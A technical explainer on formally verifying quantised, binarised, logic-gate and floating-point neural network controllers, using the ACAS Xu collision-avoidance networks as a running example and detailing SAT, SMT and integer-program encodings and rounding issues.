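# Formal verification of quantised and Boolean neural network controllers, compared with floating-point policies

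## Controllers, number formats and exact verification

A controller is a function that maps observations of a system, such as sensor readings, to actions, such as commands. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a controller is called a policy. Many controllers today are neural networks, which engineers usually check by simulating a large number of cases. These simulations do not show what the network does on untested inputs. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically how the network behaves on every input in a stated range.

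The way a learned controller stores its numbers may affect whether anyone can prove that it never gives a forbidden command. A network can compute with single bits, small integers or floating-point numbers, the format of ordinary scientific software. There are two kinds of single-bit network. A binarised network has weights and activations that each take one of two values. A logic-gate network uses Boolean gates (AND, OR and the like) or small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. "Boolean network" here means a trained network of either kind, not the biologists' model of gene regulation with the same name. A quantised network computes with integers or fixed-point numbers of few bits.

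### ACAS Xu, the running example

Much of the research has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby intruder and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Its designers first worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needed over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified flight hardware, and that researchers trained neural networks to replace it using less than 3 megabytes.

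The system has seven inputs and five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Two of the inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, only select which network to run. With five previous advisories and nine time values, there are 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and computes a score for every advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

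Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Their property φ3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship.

| Input | Range in property φ3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees to either side |
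| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | at least 3.10 radians, almost exactly opposite |
| Ownship's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |
| Previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation | 42 of the 45 combinations |

Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 of the 45 networks. It does not cover the other three, which handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute.

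φ3 is an open-loop property, a claim about a single evaluation of the network. It is also a modest one. At the speeds in the table the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so two aircraft at the same altitude would meet in under a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly move the ownship out of the way. What people want from the system is that the aircraft never collide. That is a closed-loop property: it concerns the network and the aircraft running together over time, each advisory changing the situation from which the next one follows.

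An open-loop proof does not establish that the closed-loop system is safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) defined a collision as any approach to within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an immediate response to each advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They still found starting positions from which the original networks led to collisions. In one case the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Closed-loop proofs need a model of the aircraft's motion as well as of the network, and the tools for them are less developed. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls open-loop analysis "step-wise" and closed-loop analysis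 "multi-step", and rates the step-wise tools as the most mature.

### The verification query

An open-loop property has a standard form. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The verification query is a search:

Is there an input x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y?

For φ3, X is the box in the table, and Y contains every list of five scores in which at least one other advisory has a lower score than clear of conflict. An output lies outside Y when the score for clear of conflict is less than or equal to each of the other four, which gives four simple inequalities.

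If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable, which means that the property fails, and the solver returns the input as a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable, and the property holds for every input in X. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to a property they call φ8, which requires the network to either repeat the previous advisory or give clear of conflict when that advisory was a weak left turn and the vertical separation is large. The network did neither on the input that the solver returned, and the discrepancy matched one already seen in simulations. Some authors, including Marzari and colleagues, let Y stand for the unsafe outputs and look for an f(x) inside it, which is the same search.

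### SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by AND, OR and NOT, and decides whether any assignment of values makes the whole formula true. For example, (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT b) is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true. The last part requires b to be false, so the first part requires a to be true, which makes the middle part false. Solvers do this kind of reasoning on formulas with very many variables, and a network of logic gates can be written directly as such a formula.

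An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts arithmetic statements, such as inequalities between real numbers or operations on bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. Usually, a SAT engine selects which statements to treat as true, and a second program checks whether the arithmetic allows that combination. If it doesn't, the engine backtracks and tries another. A ReLU neuron with input x and output y is written as the statement "if x ≥ 0 then y = x, otherwise y = 0".

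A mixed-integer program, or MILP, reaches the same end with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on, and M is a constant larger than any value that the neuron can reach:

y ≥ 0, y ≤ M·b, x ≤ M·b, −M·(1 − b) ≤ x − y ≤ M·(1 − b)

The last condition forces y = x when b = 1, and the others force y = 0 and x ≤ 0 when b = 0. Small-integer networks also translate into integer programs or bit-vector formulas.

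Verification is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, and a naive solver might try them all. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, treats the ReLU as a basic operation of its arithmetic and postpones choosing between on and off for as long as it can. For φ3, it split into cases a total of 52,080 times across all 42 networks, a tiny fraction of the number of possible patterns.

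A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and memory. Reluplex is a complete algorithm, but it ran out of time on φ7, the property that a large vertical separation never leads to a strong turn.

Many fast verifiers give up completeness but keep soundness. They use bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute a range containing each neuron's possible values. Suppose two neurons always carry the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. Because bound propagation doesn't record that the two numbers are equal, it gives a range from −1 to 1. It therefore cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5, although anything it does prove is correct. Splitting the input range into pieces and repeating the calculation on each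 tightens the bounds, and some of these tools become complete if the splitting is exhaustive.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a slightly different definition of completeness, under which the verifier must confirm every true property. They point out that completeness alone is worth little, because even a plain search for counterexamples, run on the deployed network, meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none.

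### One bit, fixed point and floating point

A one-bit number has two possible values, which usually represent −1 and +1 in a binarised network. Multiplying two of these numbers takes a single logic gate, and adding many of them only requires counting, so neither operation needs rounding.

A fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a fixed power of two. With eight bits, four of them for the fraction, the available numbers are the integers from −128 to 127 divided by 16, which gives a range of −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. The number 0.3 rounds to 0.3125, the nearest available value. The sum 7.5 + 1 is too large for the format, so some hardware returns the largest value, 7.9375, and some wraps round to −7.5. For a steering command, that could be the difference between hard right and hard left, so an exact proof has to include the hardware's overflow rule. As long as nothing overflows,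 fixed-point addition is exact and the order of the terms doesn't affect the result.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand and an exponent. Apart from zero and a few special values, every floating-point number has the form ±(1 + k/2^p)·2^E, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^p − 1. Single precision, the 32-bit format that the ACAS Xu networks use, has p = 23 and eight exponent bits. Double precision has p = 52 and eleven exponent bits. The spacing between neighbouring values grows with their size. In single precision, neighbouring values are 1/8192 of a foot apart near 1,500 feet and 1/256 of a foot apart near 60,000 feet.

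Because of the uneven spacing, the result of an addition can depend on its order. In double precision the numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule (round to the nearest value, and in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is 0) sends it back to 2^53. Adding another 1 has the same effect. So

(2^53 + 1) + 1 = 2^53, but 2^53 + (1 + 1) = 2^53 + 2.

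Changing the precision also changes results. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Most neurons in an ACAS Xu network add 50 products and a constant, and parallel hardware may group these terms differently, sometimes from one run to the next. The stored weights therefore do not determine the network's output down to the last bit.

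Floating-point networks permit exact proofs, as Boolean and integer networks do, because floating-point numbers also take finitely many values. A 32-bit number has at most 2^32 values, so the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have at most 2^160 combinations. Processors add floating-point numbers using circuits of logic gates. Once the rounding rule and the order of operations are fixed, the whole network is one very large Boolean circuit, and a SAT solver could in principle decide any query about it. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) treat fixed-point and floating-point numbers together, as finite sets of fractions with rules for rounding and overflow. They conclude that quantisation by itself does not make verification easier in the worst case.

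The size of the exact encoding depends heavily on the number format. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, each of which multiplies one number. Multiplying two single-precision significands by the schoolbook method takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, or about 7.5 million for the network. A network of the same shape needs about 830,000 with 8-bit integers and 13,000 with single bits. A solver can simplify much of this because the weights are known constants. But floating-point addition also requires steps that integer addition does not. For every addition, the circuit has to compare two exponents, shift one significand to line it up with the other, add, shift back and round.

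### The real-number model and the network that runs

Most verifiers of floating-point networks avoid that cost by using the real-number model, which treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, without rounding. Bit-exact verification instead concerns the values that the implementation computes, including rounding and overflow.

Szász and colleagues distinguish the two problems. The real-number claim covers every real input in X, while the running network receives only inputs that its format can represent. The implementation may also have rounded the weights. Where the order of addition can vary, a single input has a set of possible outputs, all of which must be acceptable. Neither claim implies the other. A score that slightly exceeds its rival in exact arithmetic may tie with it after rounding, and the tie may change the advisory.

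Reluplex analyses the real-number model, but for speed it calculates in double precision, which introduces a separate source of error. It checks the accumulated error after every 5,000 basic steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues concede that this "does not guarantee soundness". Exact arithmetic in the solver would remove that doubt, but the proof would still be about the real-number model. The result for φ3 is therefore separated from the 32-bit networks by both the solver's rounding error and the difference between real-number and 32-bit arithmetic.

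VNN-LIB, the field's common query language, long gave users no way to specify whether a claim was about real numbers or machine arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version in which every input and output has a type. The type can be a machine format, such as float32 or int32, or "real", which permits the solver to reason about real numbers and means the user accepts that the answer may be unsound for the network that runs. The machine types are hard to honour because the networks are stored in ONNX, a file format with no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write a definition for a subset of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

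## Turning binary and logic-gate networks into SAT formulas

A SAT formula can describe the exact arithmetic of a network of single bits. SAT solvers take a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is one or more literals joined by OR, and each literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is true when every clause is true. The unsatisfiable example in the previous section has three clauses, the last of which is the single literal NOT b. To verify a network, an encoder program writes clauses for every neuron or gate, adds clauses for the input range and the forbidden outputs, and passes the list to the solver.

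*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) presented what it describes as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network. The encoding works because a binarised neuron only counts the inputs that match its weights and compares that count with a threshold, which can be written as a Boolean formula.

### A binarised neuron as a count

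A neuron with three inputs, weights +1, −1 and +1, and threshold 0 fires when x1 − x2 + x3 is at least 0, where each input is −1 or +1. An input with the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and an input with the opposite sign subtracts 1. If k inputs have the same sign as their weights, the sum is k − (3 − k) = 2k − 3, which is at least 0 when k is at least 1.5. Since k is a whole number, the neuron fires exactly when at least two inputs have the same sign as their weights.

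Now let "true" stand for +1 and "false" for −1. The second input agrees with its weight when it is false, so the output y is true exactly when at least two of the literals x1, NOT x2 and x3 are true. A condition that at least, or at most, a given number of Boolean variables are true is a cardinality constraint. This one takes six clauses:

| Case | Clause |
|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 agree, so y is true | NOT x1 OR x2 OR y |
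| Inputs 1 and 3 agree, so y is true | NOT x1 OR NOT x3 OR y |
| Inputs 2 and 3 agree, so y is true | x2 OR NOT x3 OR y |
| Inputs 1 and 2 disagree, so y is false | x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT y |
| Inputs 1 and 3 disagree, so y is false | x1 OR x3 OR NOT y |
| Inputs 2 and 3 disagree, so y is false | NOT x2 OR x3 OR NOT y |

Among any three inputs, either at least two agree with their weights or at least two disagree, so the clauses determine y for all eight input combinations. In general, a neuron with n inputs, a of which agree with their weights, has the sum 2a − n. This sum reaches a threshold C when a is at least (C + n)/2, rounded up.

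Most binarised networks also apply batch normalisation, which rescales each sum before the network takes its sign. If s is the weighted sum and b a constant, the neuron fires when

α·(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of s + b during training, and α and γ are trained numbers. These are all real numbers, but they do not survive into the formula. For positive α, the condition is the same as s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. The left side is a whole number, so the encoder can round the right side up without changing any answer. In an example by Narodytska and colleagues, a neuron has weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side comes to about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. With two inputs s = 2a − 2, so the neuron fires when at least one input agrees. The five constants have turned the neuron into an OR gate, y = x1 OR NOT x2.

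If α is negative, the comparison reverses and the neuron fires when s is at most the right side rounded down. Jia and Rinard (2020) write out this case in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. If the deployed program still computes the normalisation in floating point, its result could differ from the formula's when the right side is extremely close to a whole number. An engineer can check for this by running the deployed code on every value of s, since there are only n + 1, or avoid it by deploying the whole-number threshold instead.

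The output layer also reduces to counting. Suppose two advisories have scores that are ±1-weighted sums of the same bits. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the bits with equal weights and doubles the rest, so halving the difference leaves another cardinality constraint. If ACAS Xu used binarised networks, requiring "clear of conflict" to have the lowest of the five scores would take four such comparisons.

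### Larger counts

Listing every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron needs at least D of its n inputs to agree, this encoding needs one clause for every group of D inputs and one for every group of n − D + 1. With n = 3 and D = 2, that makes six clauses. With n = 50 and D = 25, it makes about 250 trillion.

Encoders avoid this with auxiliary variables that store intermediate results. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which goes through the literals in order. Its variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This means that either at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or at least j − 1 of them are true and the ith literal is also true.

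r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (literal i AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

The last variable, r(n, D), is the neuron's output. Defining each auxiliary variable takes at most four clauses, so the 50-input neuron, which has about 1,250 of them, needs about 5,000 clauses.

A sorting network can also check whether at least D of n input bits are true. It is built from comparators, each of which takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND, placing a true bit ahead of a false one. After enough comparators, all the true bits are at the front, so the bit in position D is true exactly when at least D inputs are. Jia and Rinard give the size of a sequential counter as proportional to n·D, and that of a cardinality network, a relative of the sorting network, as proportional to n·(log D)². In their tests, neither was consistently faster to solve.

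Even with a compact encoding, a network with 250 neurons of the size above yields 1.25 million clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a few hundred neurons can easily produce millions of variables and clauses. But the number of clauses is only a rough guide to difficulty. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) point out in *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* that random formulas with hundreds of clauses tend to be much harder than industrial ones with millions. For a fixed problem, smaller encodings do tend to be faster to solve, and the same researchers found that cardinality encodings with fewer but longer clauses sometimes outperform the classical ones.

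Narodytska and colleagues also divide the search by cutting the formula after the network's first block of layers. One solver call finds an input and the bits that the first block computes from it, and a second call checks whether those bits can lead to a forbidden output. If they can't, the second call returns a reason, which often applies to many other bit patterns too. Adding this reason to the first formula as a constraint excludes all of these patterns at once. The process ends with a counterexample, or with a proof when no candidates remain.

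### Counting inside the solver

The auxiliary variables only encode a count, which a solver can track without them. MiniSatCS, which Jia and Rinard built by extending an existing SAT solver, therefore stores each neuron as a single reified cardinality constraint. "Reified" means that the truth of the constraint is itself a variable, here the output y.

A modern SAT solver repeatedly guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. With a sequential counter, the solver has to propagate the consequences of each guess through a grid of auxiliary variables. MiniSatCS instead keeps running totals of how many of each neuron's literals are true and how many are false so far.

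The solver uses these totals to infer y from the literals and the literals from y. In the three-input example, two true literals make y true, whatever the third is. If y is true and one literal is false, the other two must be true. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it builds an ordinary clause from the responsible literals, so it creates clauses like the six in the table only as it needs them.

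Solvers for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0-or-1 variables, can also avoid the auxiliary variables. Let S be the number of true literals in the example neuron, and let y be its output, 0 or 1. The constraint 2y ≤ S ≤ 2y + 1 then encodes the whole neuron. Jia and Rinard also tried this approach, but found MiniSatCS faster.

Native cardinality constraints make a solver's results harder to check. When an ordinary SAT solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, it can also produce a proof that a separate program checks. The standard proof format has no notation for cardinality constraints, so a user of MiniSatCS has to trust its code. Yang and colleagues extended the format, adapted another solver to it and built a formally verified checker. Their example contains the same neuron as the table, written as a line of numbers with the literals 1, −2 and 3, the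 threshold 2 and the output variable 4. It also fixes the output as false. From these two facts, the proof derives "NOT x1 OR NOT x3" in one step, which the checker confirms by counting. The work exposed a bug in how their own solver tracked these constraints.

Jia and Rinard also trained networks to be easier to verify by setting many weights to zero, since a zero weight removes an input from the count. Earlier training methods set small weights to zero, but in image networks this mostly thinned out one large layer and left the others dense. Jia and Rinard instead gave every weight a separate trainable on-off switch. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, both methods set more than 80% of all weights to zero, but the switches removed 91% of the first layer's weights, compared with 16% for the older method. The network trained with switches was thousands of times faster to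 verify.

They also lowered the thresholds by adding a penalty during training. MiniSatCS writes a neuron as "at most b of the n literals are true". A small b shrinks the sequential counter and lets the solver conclude that y is false as soon as b + 1 literals are true. It also makes the output more predictable. If 50 literals were independent coin tosses, "at most 25" would hold a little more than half the time and "at most 3" about twice in 100 billion. Real inputs are not independent coin tosses, but a small b still leaves the solver much less to explore.

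The penalty reduces accuracy. In a larger digit network, trained to resist altered images, the average b fell from 148 to 2.7 and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. In a similar network for colour photographs, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.2%. A designer who wants easy proofs may therefore have to accept a noticeably less accurate network.

### Networks that are only partly binarised

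Many networks combine binary layers with ordinary ones. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a digit classifier whose first block omits the sign function, a common way to improve accuracy. The second block therefore receives real-valued sums. SAT has no variables for real numbers, so it cannot express such a network directly. An encoder could write out the floating-point circuits of the ordinary layers bit by bit, which would take the resources estimated in the previous section.

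Amir and colleagues used SMT instead, extending the Reluplex algorithm, which Katz and colleagues had built for ReLU networks. They treated f = sign(v) as two cases, each with only linear conditions: either v ≥ 0 and f = 1, or v < 0 and f = −1.

In a toy example, a neuron computes v = 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 1), f is the sign of v, and the output is 2f. The query is whether the output can be at most 5 with x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The solver starts with values that satisfy the linear equations: x1 = 1, x2 = 0, v = 1, f = −1 and an output of −2. Since v is positive, f should be 1, so the solver changes it. The output no longer equals 2f, so the solver changes the output to 2. All the constraints now hold, so the query is satisfiable. If repeated repairs don't satisfy all the constraints, the solver splits the sign function into its two cases and tries each.

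Every split can double the work, so the solver first tries to rule cases out by computing bounds. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with an input x between −1 and 1 and the output sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2). Bounding each sign separately gives a lower bound of −2. A linear relaxation, which encloses each sign function in a trapezoid and keeps track of the shared x, gives −8/9. The true minimum is 0, because no x makes both signs negative. The relaxation is enough to prove that the output never falls to −1, but proving that it never falls to −0.5 would need a split.

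This method is less exact than the SAT encoding. Linear programming cannot express the strict inequality v < 0, so the solver uses v ≤ −ε, where ε is a small positive number. An input that produces a v between −ε and 0 fits neither case, so the solver can miss it. Amir and colleagues therefore claim soundness only for a sufficiently small ε. Fully binarised neurons avoid this problem because their sums change in steps of 2. The ordinary layers also bring back the difference between real-number and machine arithmetic.

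### Gates and lookup tables

Logic-gate networks are simpler to encode, because their units do not count. Each unit is one of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. The gate c = a AND b takes three clauses:

(NOT a OR NOT b OR c) AND (a OR NOT c) AND (b OR NOT c)

XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, takes four clauses. No two-input gate needs more, because one clause can fix the output for each of the four input combinations.

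Lookup tables can be encoded in the same way. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) build robot controllers from tables with k inputs, usually six. A table stores one output bit for each of the 2^k input combinations, and k = 2 gives an ordinary logic-gate network. Each row becomes one clause. For example, if a table with inputs a, b and c and output y outputs 1 when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the clause for that row is NOT a OR b OR NOT c OR y. A k-input table therefore needs at most 2^k clauses. A six-input table needs at most 64, and a layer of 1,024 such tables needs at most 65,536.

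Rows with the same output can often share a clause. The neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 can also be written as a three-input truth table, and its eight row clauses merge into the six in the table above. The worst case is parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. Its rows never merge, so parity of six inputs needs all 64 clauses. Auxiliary variables reduce this to 20 clauses by encoding parity as a chain of five XOR gates. Krapivin and colleagues prove that, with auxiliary variables, any function of k inputs can be encoded in a number of clauses proportional to 2^(k/2), and that some functions need that many.

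A logic-gate classifier also counts bits at its output. It divides its last layer into one block of bits per class and picks the class with the most true bits. In Kresse and Lampert's controllers, each block belongs to one motor, and a final table converts the number of true bits into a command. A higher count never gives a lower command, so the claim that a command exceeds a limit can be written as a single cardinality constraint.

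### Thermometer-encoded inputs

The measurements must first be converted to bits. The usual method is thermometer encoding, which compares a number with a rising series of thresholds and sets one bit to 1 for each threshold the number reaches. With thresholds at 1,500, 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800 feet, a distance of 1,650 feet becomes 1, 1, 0, 0.

Jia and Rinard write a whole number between p and q as p plus the sum of q − p thermometer bits. These bits all have the same weight, so the first layer remains a set of cardinality constraints. Ordinary binary digits would be shorter, but their weights differ (1, 2, 4 and so on), so a neuron taking them as input would have to compute a weighted sum. Jia and Rinard also round the inputs coarsely. In their main experiments on digit images with brightness between 0 and 1, the step was 0.61, which leaves at most three shades of grey. Some of the robustness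 they prove must come from this rounding.

Four bits have 16 patterns, but only five of them are valid thermometer codes. The encoder excludes the rest by adding clauses that make each bit imply the one before it. Without these clauses, a proof would still be correct, but the solver might return a counterexample such as 0, 1, 0, 0, which no measurement can produce.

The range in a property does not have to match the thresholds. For example, if a property covers distances from 1,500 to 1,750 feet, the encoder makes the first bit true and the last bit false, which also admits distances between 1,750 and 1,800 feet. This does not change the result, because the network gives the same output at 1,720 feet as at 1,780. If it fails at 1,780 feet, it also fails at 1,720, which is inside the range.

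### Properties that compare two inputs

The verification query of the previous section covers one input at a time. Engineers may also want to know that small changes in the measurements do not change the decision anywhere in the input space. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, encode this property for logic-gate networks. They tested the encoding on classifiers of personal records, such as credit and income data, but it would also suit a controller that chooses between advisories.

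The formula contains two copies of the network, one for an input x and one for an input x′. Further clauses require each pair of thermometer codes to differ by at most e bits: if bit k is true in one code, bit k − e must be true in the other. The solver then searches for values of x and x′ for which the network gives different answers.

Only a network that gives every input the same answer can satisfy the property as stated. If two inputs receive different answers, changing one thermometer bit at a time turns one into the other, and the answer must change between two neighbouring inputs on that path. Kresse and colleagues therefore require agreement only when the network's confidence about x exceeds a threshold κ. They define confidence as the number of true output bits for the winning class divided by the total number of true output bits.

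The encoding expresses this in clauses by passing the output bits through sorting networks, one for each class and one for all classes together. Class A scores at least as high as class B if A's sorted block has a true bit in every position where B's does. The confidence condition requires that if at least i output bits are true in total, some class has more than κ·i true bits. With κ = 0.6 and ten true bits, the winning class needs at least seven. If the solver finds no such pair of inputs, the network never changes a sufficiently confident answer in response to a small change in the input.

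The published formula gives each class a variable meaning "this class wins" and requires the class to have the top score if its variable is true, but it does not require any of these variables to be true. A solver could set them all to false and trivially satisfy the requirement that the two answers differ. Adding one clause for each copy of the network, requiring some class to win, fixes this. An encoding that is exact in principle can still contain mistakes, so it makes sense to run every counterexample through the network itself.

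### Where exactness ends

The translation is exact because each unit has finitely many input combinations, and its clauses allow only the output that the unit produces for each one. Once the input bits are fixed, the clauses determine the network's values layer by layer up to the output. Satisfying assignments therefore correspond one-to-one with runs of the network, so the solver's result applies to the network itself for every allowed bit pattern.

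The SAT encoding is exact for the network itself, but not for the step that converts sensor readings into bits. Kresse and Lampert's controllers subtract an average from each observation, divide by a standard deviation, limit the result to between −10 and 10, and compare it with the thresholds. In a simulator these are floating-point operations, and rounding can move a value from just below a threshold onto it, so that the network receives different bits than exact arithmetic would give.

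The problem is easier to avoid on a physical machine, where sensors commonly deliver whole numbers from an analogue-to-digital converter. Kresse and Lampert propose building the constants into the thresholds. With an average of 2,000, a standard deviation of 311 and a threshold of 0.5, the bit switches on at 2,155.5, which means 2,156 for whole-number readings. A small table from readings to bits then replaces the floating-point step. A similar remedy works for floating-point observations. Because rounding never reverses the order of two results, each bit still switches on at one value, which a binary search through the single-precision numbers finds in about 32 steps.

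No encoding accounts for sensor error. If a range finder can be wrong by 50 feet, an intruder at 1,480 feet may produce the bits for 1,530. To prove something about the intruder's true distance, an engineer has to widen the input range by the sensor's maximum error, which has to be measured.

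## Turning fixed-point and integer networks into SMT and integer programs

A neuron in a binarised network only counts, but one in an integer network multiplies, adds, rounds and clips. Writing these operations as Boolean clauses by hand would be tedious, so verification tools express them in the bit-vector arithmetic of SMT solvers or as integer programs.

### The arithmetic of a quantised layer

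In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, introduced what they describe as the first complete verification method for quantised networks. Their networks store each weight, bias and neuron value as a fixed-point number of B bits, F of them for the fraction. A layer computes each neuron in five steps:

1. Multiply each input by its weight. Both have F fraction bits, so the product has 2F.
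2. Add the products in a wide register, the accumulator.
3. Shift the sum F places to the right, which drops its last F bits and leaves F fraction bits.
4. Add the bias.
5. Clip the result, so that negative values become 0 and values above an upper limit U become U.

For a neuron with inputs x1 to xk, weights w1 to wk and bias b, the encoder writes three constraints:

s = w1·x1 + … + wk·xk

t = b + (s >> F)

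y = 0 if t < 0, U if t ≥ U, and t otherwise

The symbol >> means right shift. Bit-vector logic has all of these operations, including the "if", so the constraints follow the program on the device line by line. The encoder then adds the input range and the negation of the required property.

The encoder has to choose a fixed width for each bit-vector. The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more, so 8-bit numbers and 50 inputs need up to 22 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues always allow enough bits to rule out overflow, because common hardware does the same. For a device with a narrower accumulator, the encoder could use the narrower width, and the bit-vectors would wrap round on overflow as the hardware does.

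A device usually adds the products to the accumulator one at a time, so a neuron with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small image, needs a chain of 783 additions. The order of the additions doesn't affect the result if there is no overflow, so Giacobbe and colleagues regroup the sum as a balanced tree ten levels deep. For a 6-bit classifier of handwritten digits, this cut the SMT solver Boolector's median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With 7 bits or more, Boolector finished none of the chain versions within 16 hours. An exact encoding of a floating-point network could not regroup the sum this way.

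The formula can also contain several copies of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues used this to measure how far a network's predictions of students' maths marks could differ for two students identical except for gender. They raised the permitted difference until the formula became unsatisfiable, which happened at 17 marks out of 100 for a 7-bit network. The same method could measure how much a controller's command changes when a single sensor reading does.

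### Where the rounding happens

The shift in step 3 discards information, and the result depends on when the shift happens. For example, a neuron with two fraction bits stores values as multiples of 0.25. If both weights are 0.75 (stored as 3) and both inputs are 0.25 (stored as 1), each product is 3/16 and the exact sum is 6/16, or 0.375.

| Rounding scheme | Integer calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
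| Truncate each product, then add | (3 >> 2) + (3 >> 2) = 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Add, then truncate the sum | (3 + 3) >> 2 = 1 | 0.25 |
| Add, then round to the nearest value, with ties upward | 6/4 = 1.5, which becomes 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the controller orders a turn when this output is at least 0.25. The device that truncates each product does not turn, but the other two do. All three use the same weights and number format, so the encoding must also copy the deployed program's rounding scheme.

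The bias raises the same problem. Giacobbe and colleagues round it to F fraction bits and add it after the shift. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Mistry, Saha and Biswas keep 2F fraction bits for the bias and add it before the shift. With a bias of 0.125, or 2 sixteenths, adding it before the shift gives (6 + 2) >> 2 = 2, which represents 0.5. Truncating the bias to F fraction bits first makes it 0, and the output stays at 0.25.

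Negative sums also need careful rounding. An arithmetic right shift, the usual one for signed numbers, rounds down, so −3 >> 2 is −1, while rounding towards zero would give 0. Giacobbe and colleagues describe their rounding as towards zero, but their formula uses the arithmetic shift. With a stored bias of 1, the neuron outputs 0 under the formula and 1 under the description. An engineer can catch such mismatches by fixing the formula's inputs to known values, solving for the outputs and comparing them with the device's.

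### Bit-blasting

An SMT solver usually decides a bit-vector formula by reducing it to SAT. This reduction, called bit-blasting, replaces each bit-vector with one Boolean variable per bit and each operation with clauses for a circuit that computes it. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that Boolector first tries a fast, incomplete search for a satisfying assignment and bit-blasts the formula if the search fails.

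A shift by a fixed number of places needs no clauses, because it only renames bits. Addition works as it does on paper, from right to left. At each position, a small circuit called a full adder takes one bit from each number and the carry from the position before. The new carry is true when at least two of these three bits are true. This is the same kind of function as the three-input neuron in the previous section, and it also takes six clauses. The sum bit is the parity of the three bits and takes eight clauses. A 20-bit addition therefore takes 20 × 14 = 280 clauses.

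Multiplication is the hardest operation for the solver. The schoolbook method makes a shifted copy of one number for each bit of the other and adds the copies. For two unknown 8-bit numbers, this takes 64 AND gates and seven additions, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the circuit's size. The circuit is also hard to reason about because a bit in the middle of the product depends on many pairs of input bits through long chains of carries. The solver may have to try values for most of the input bits before it can derive anything about the output.

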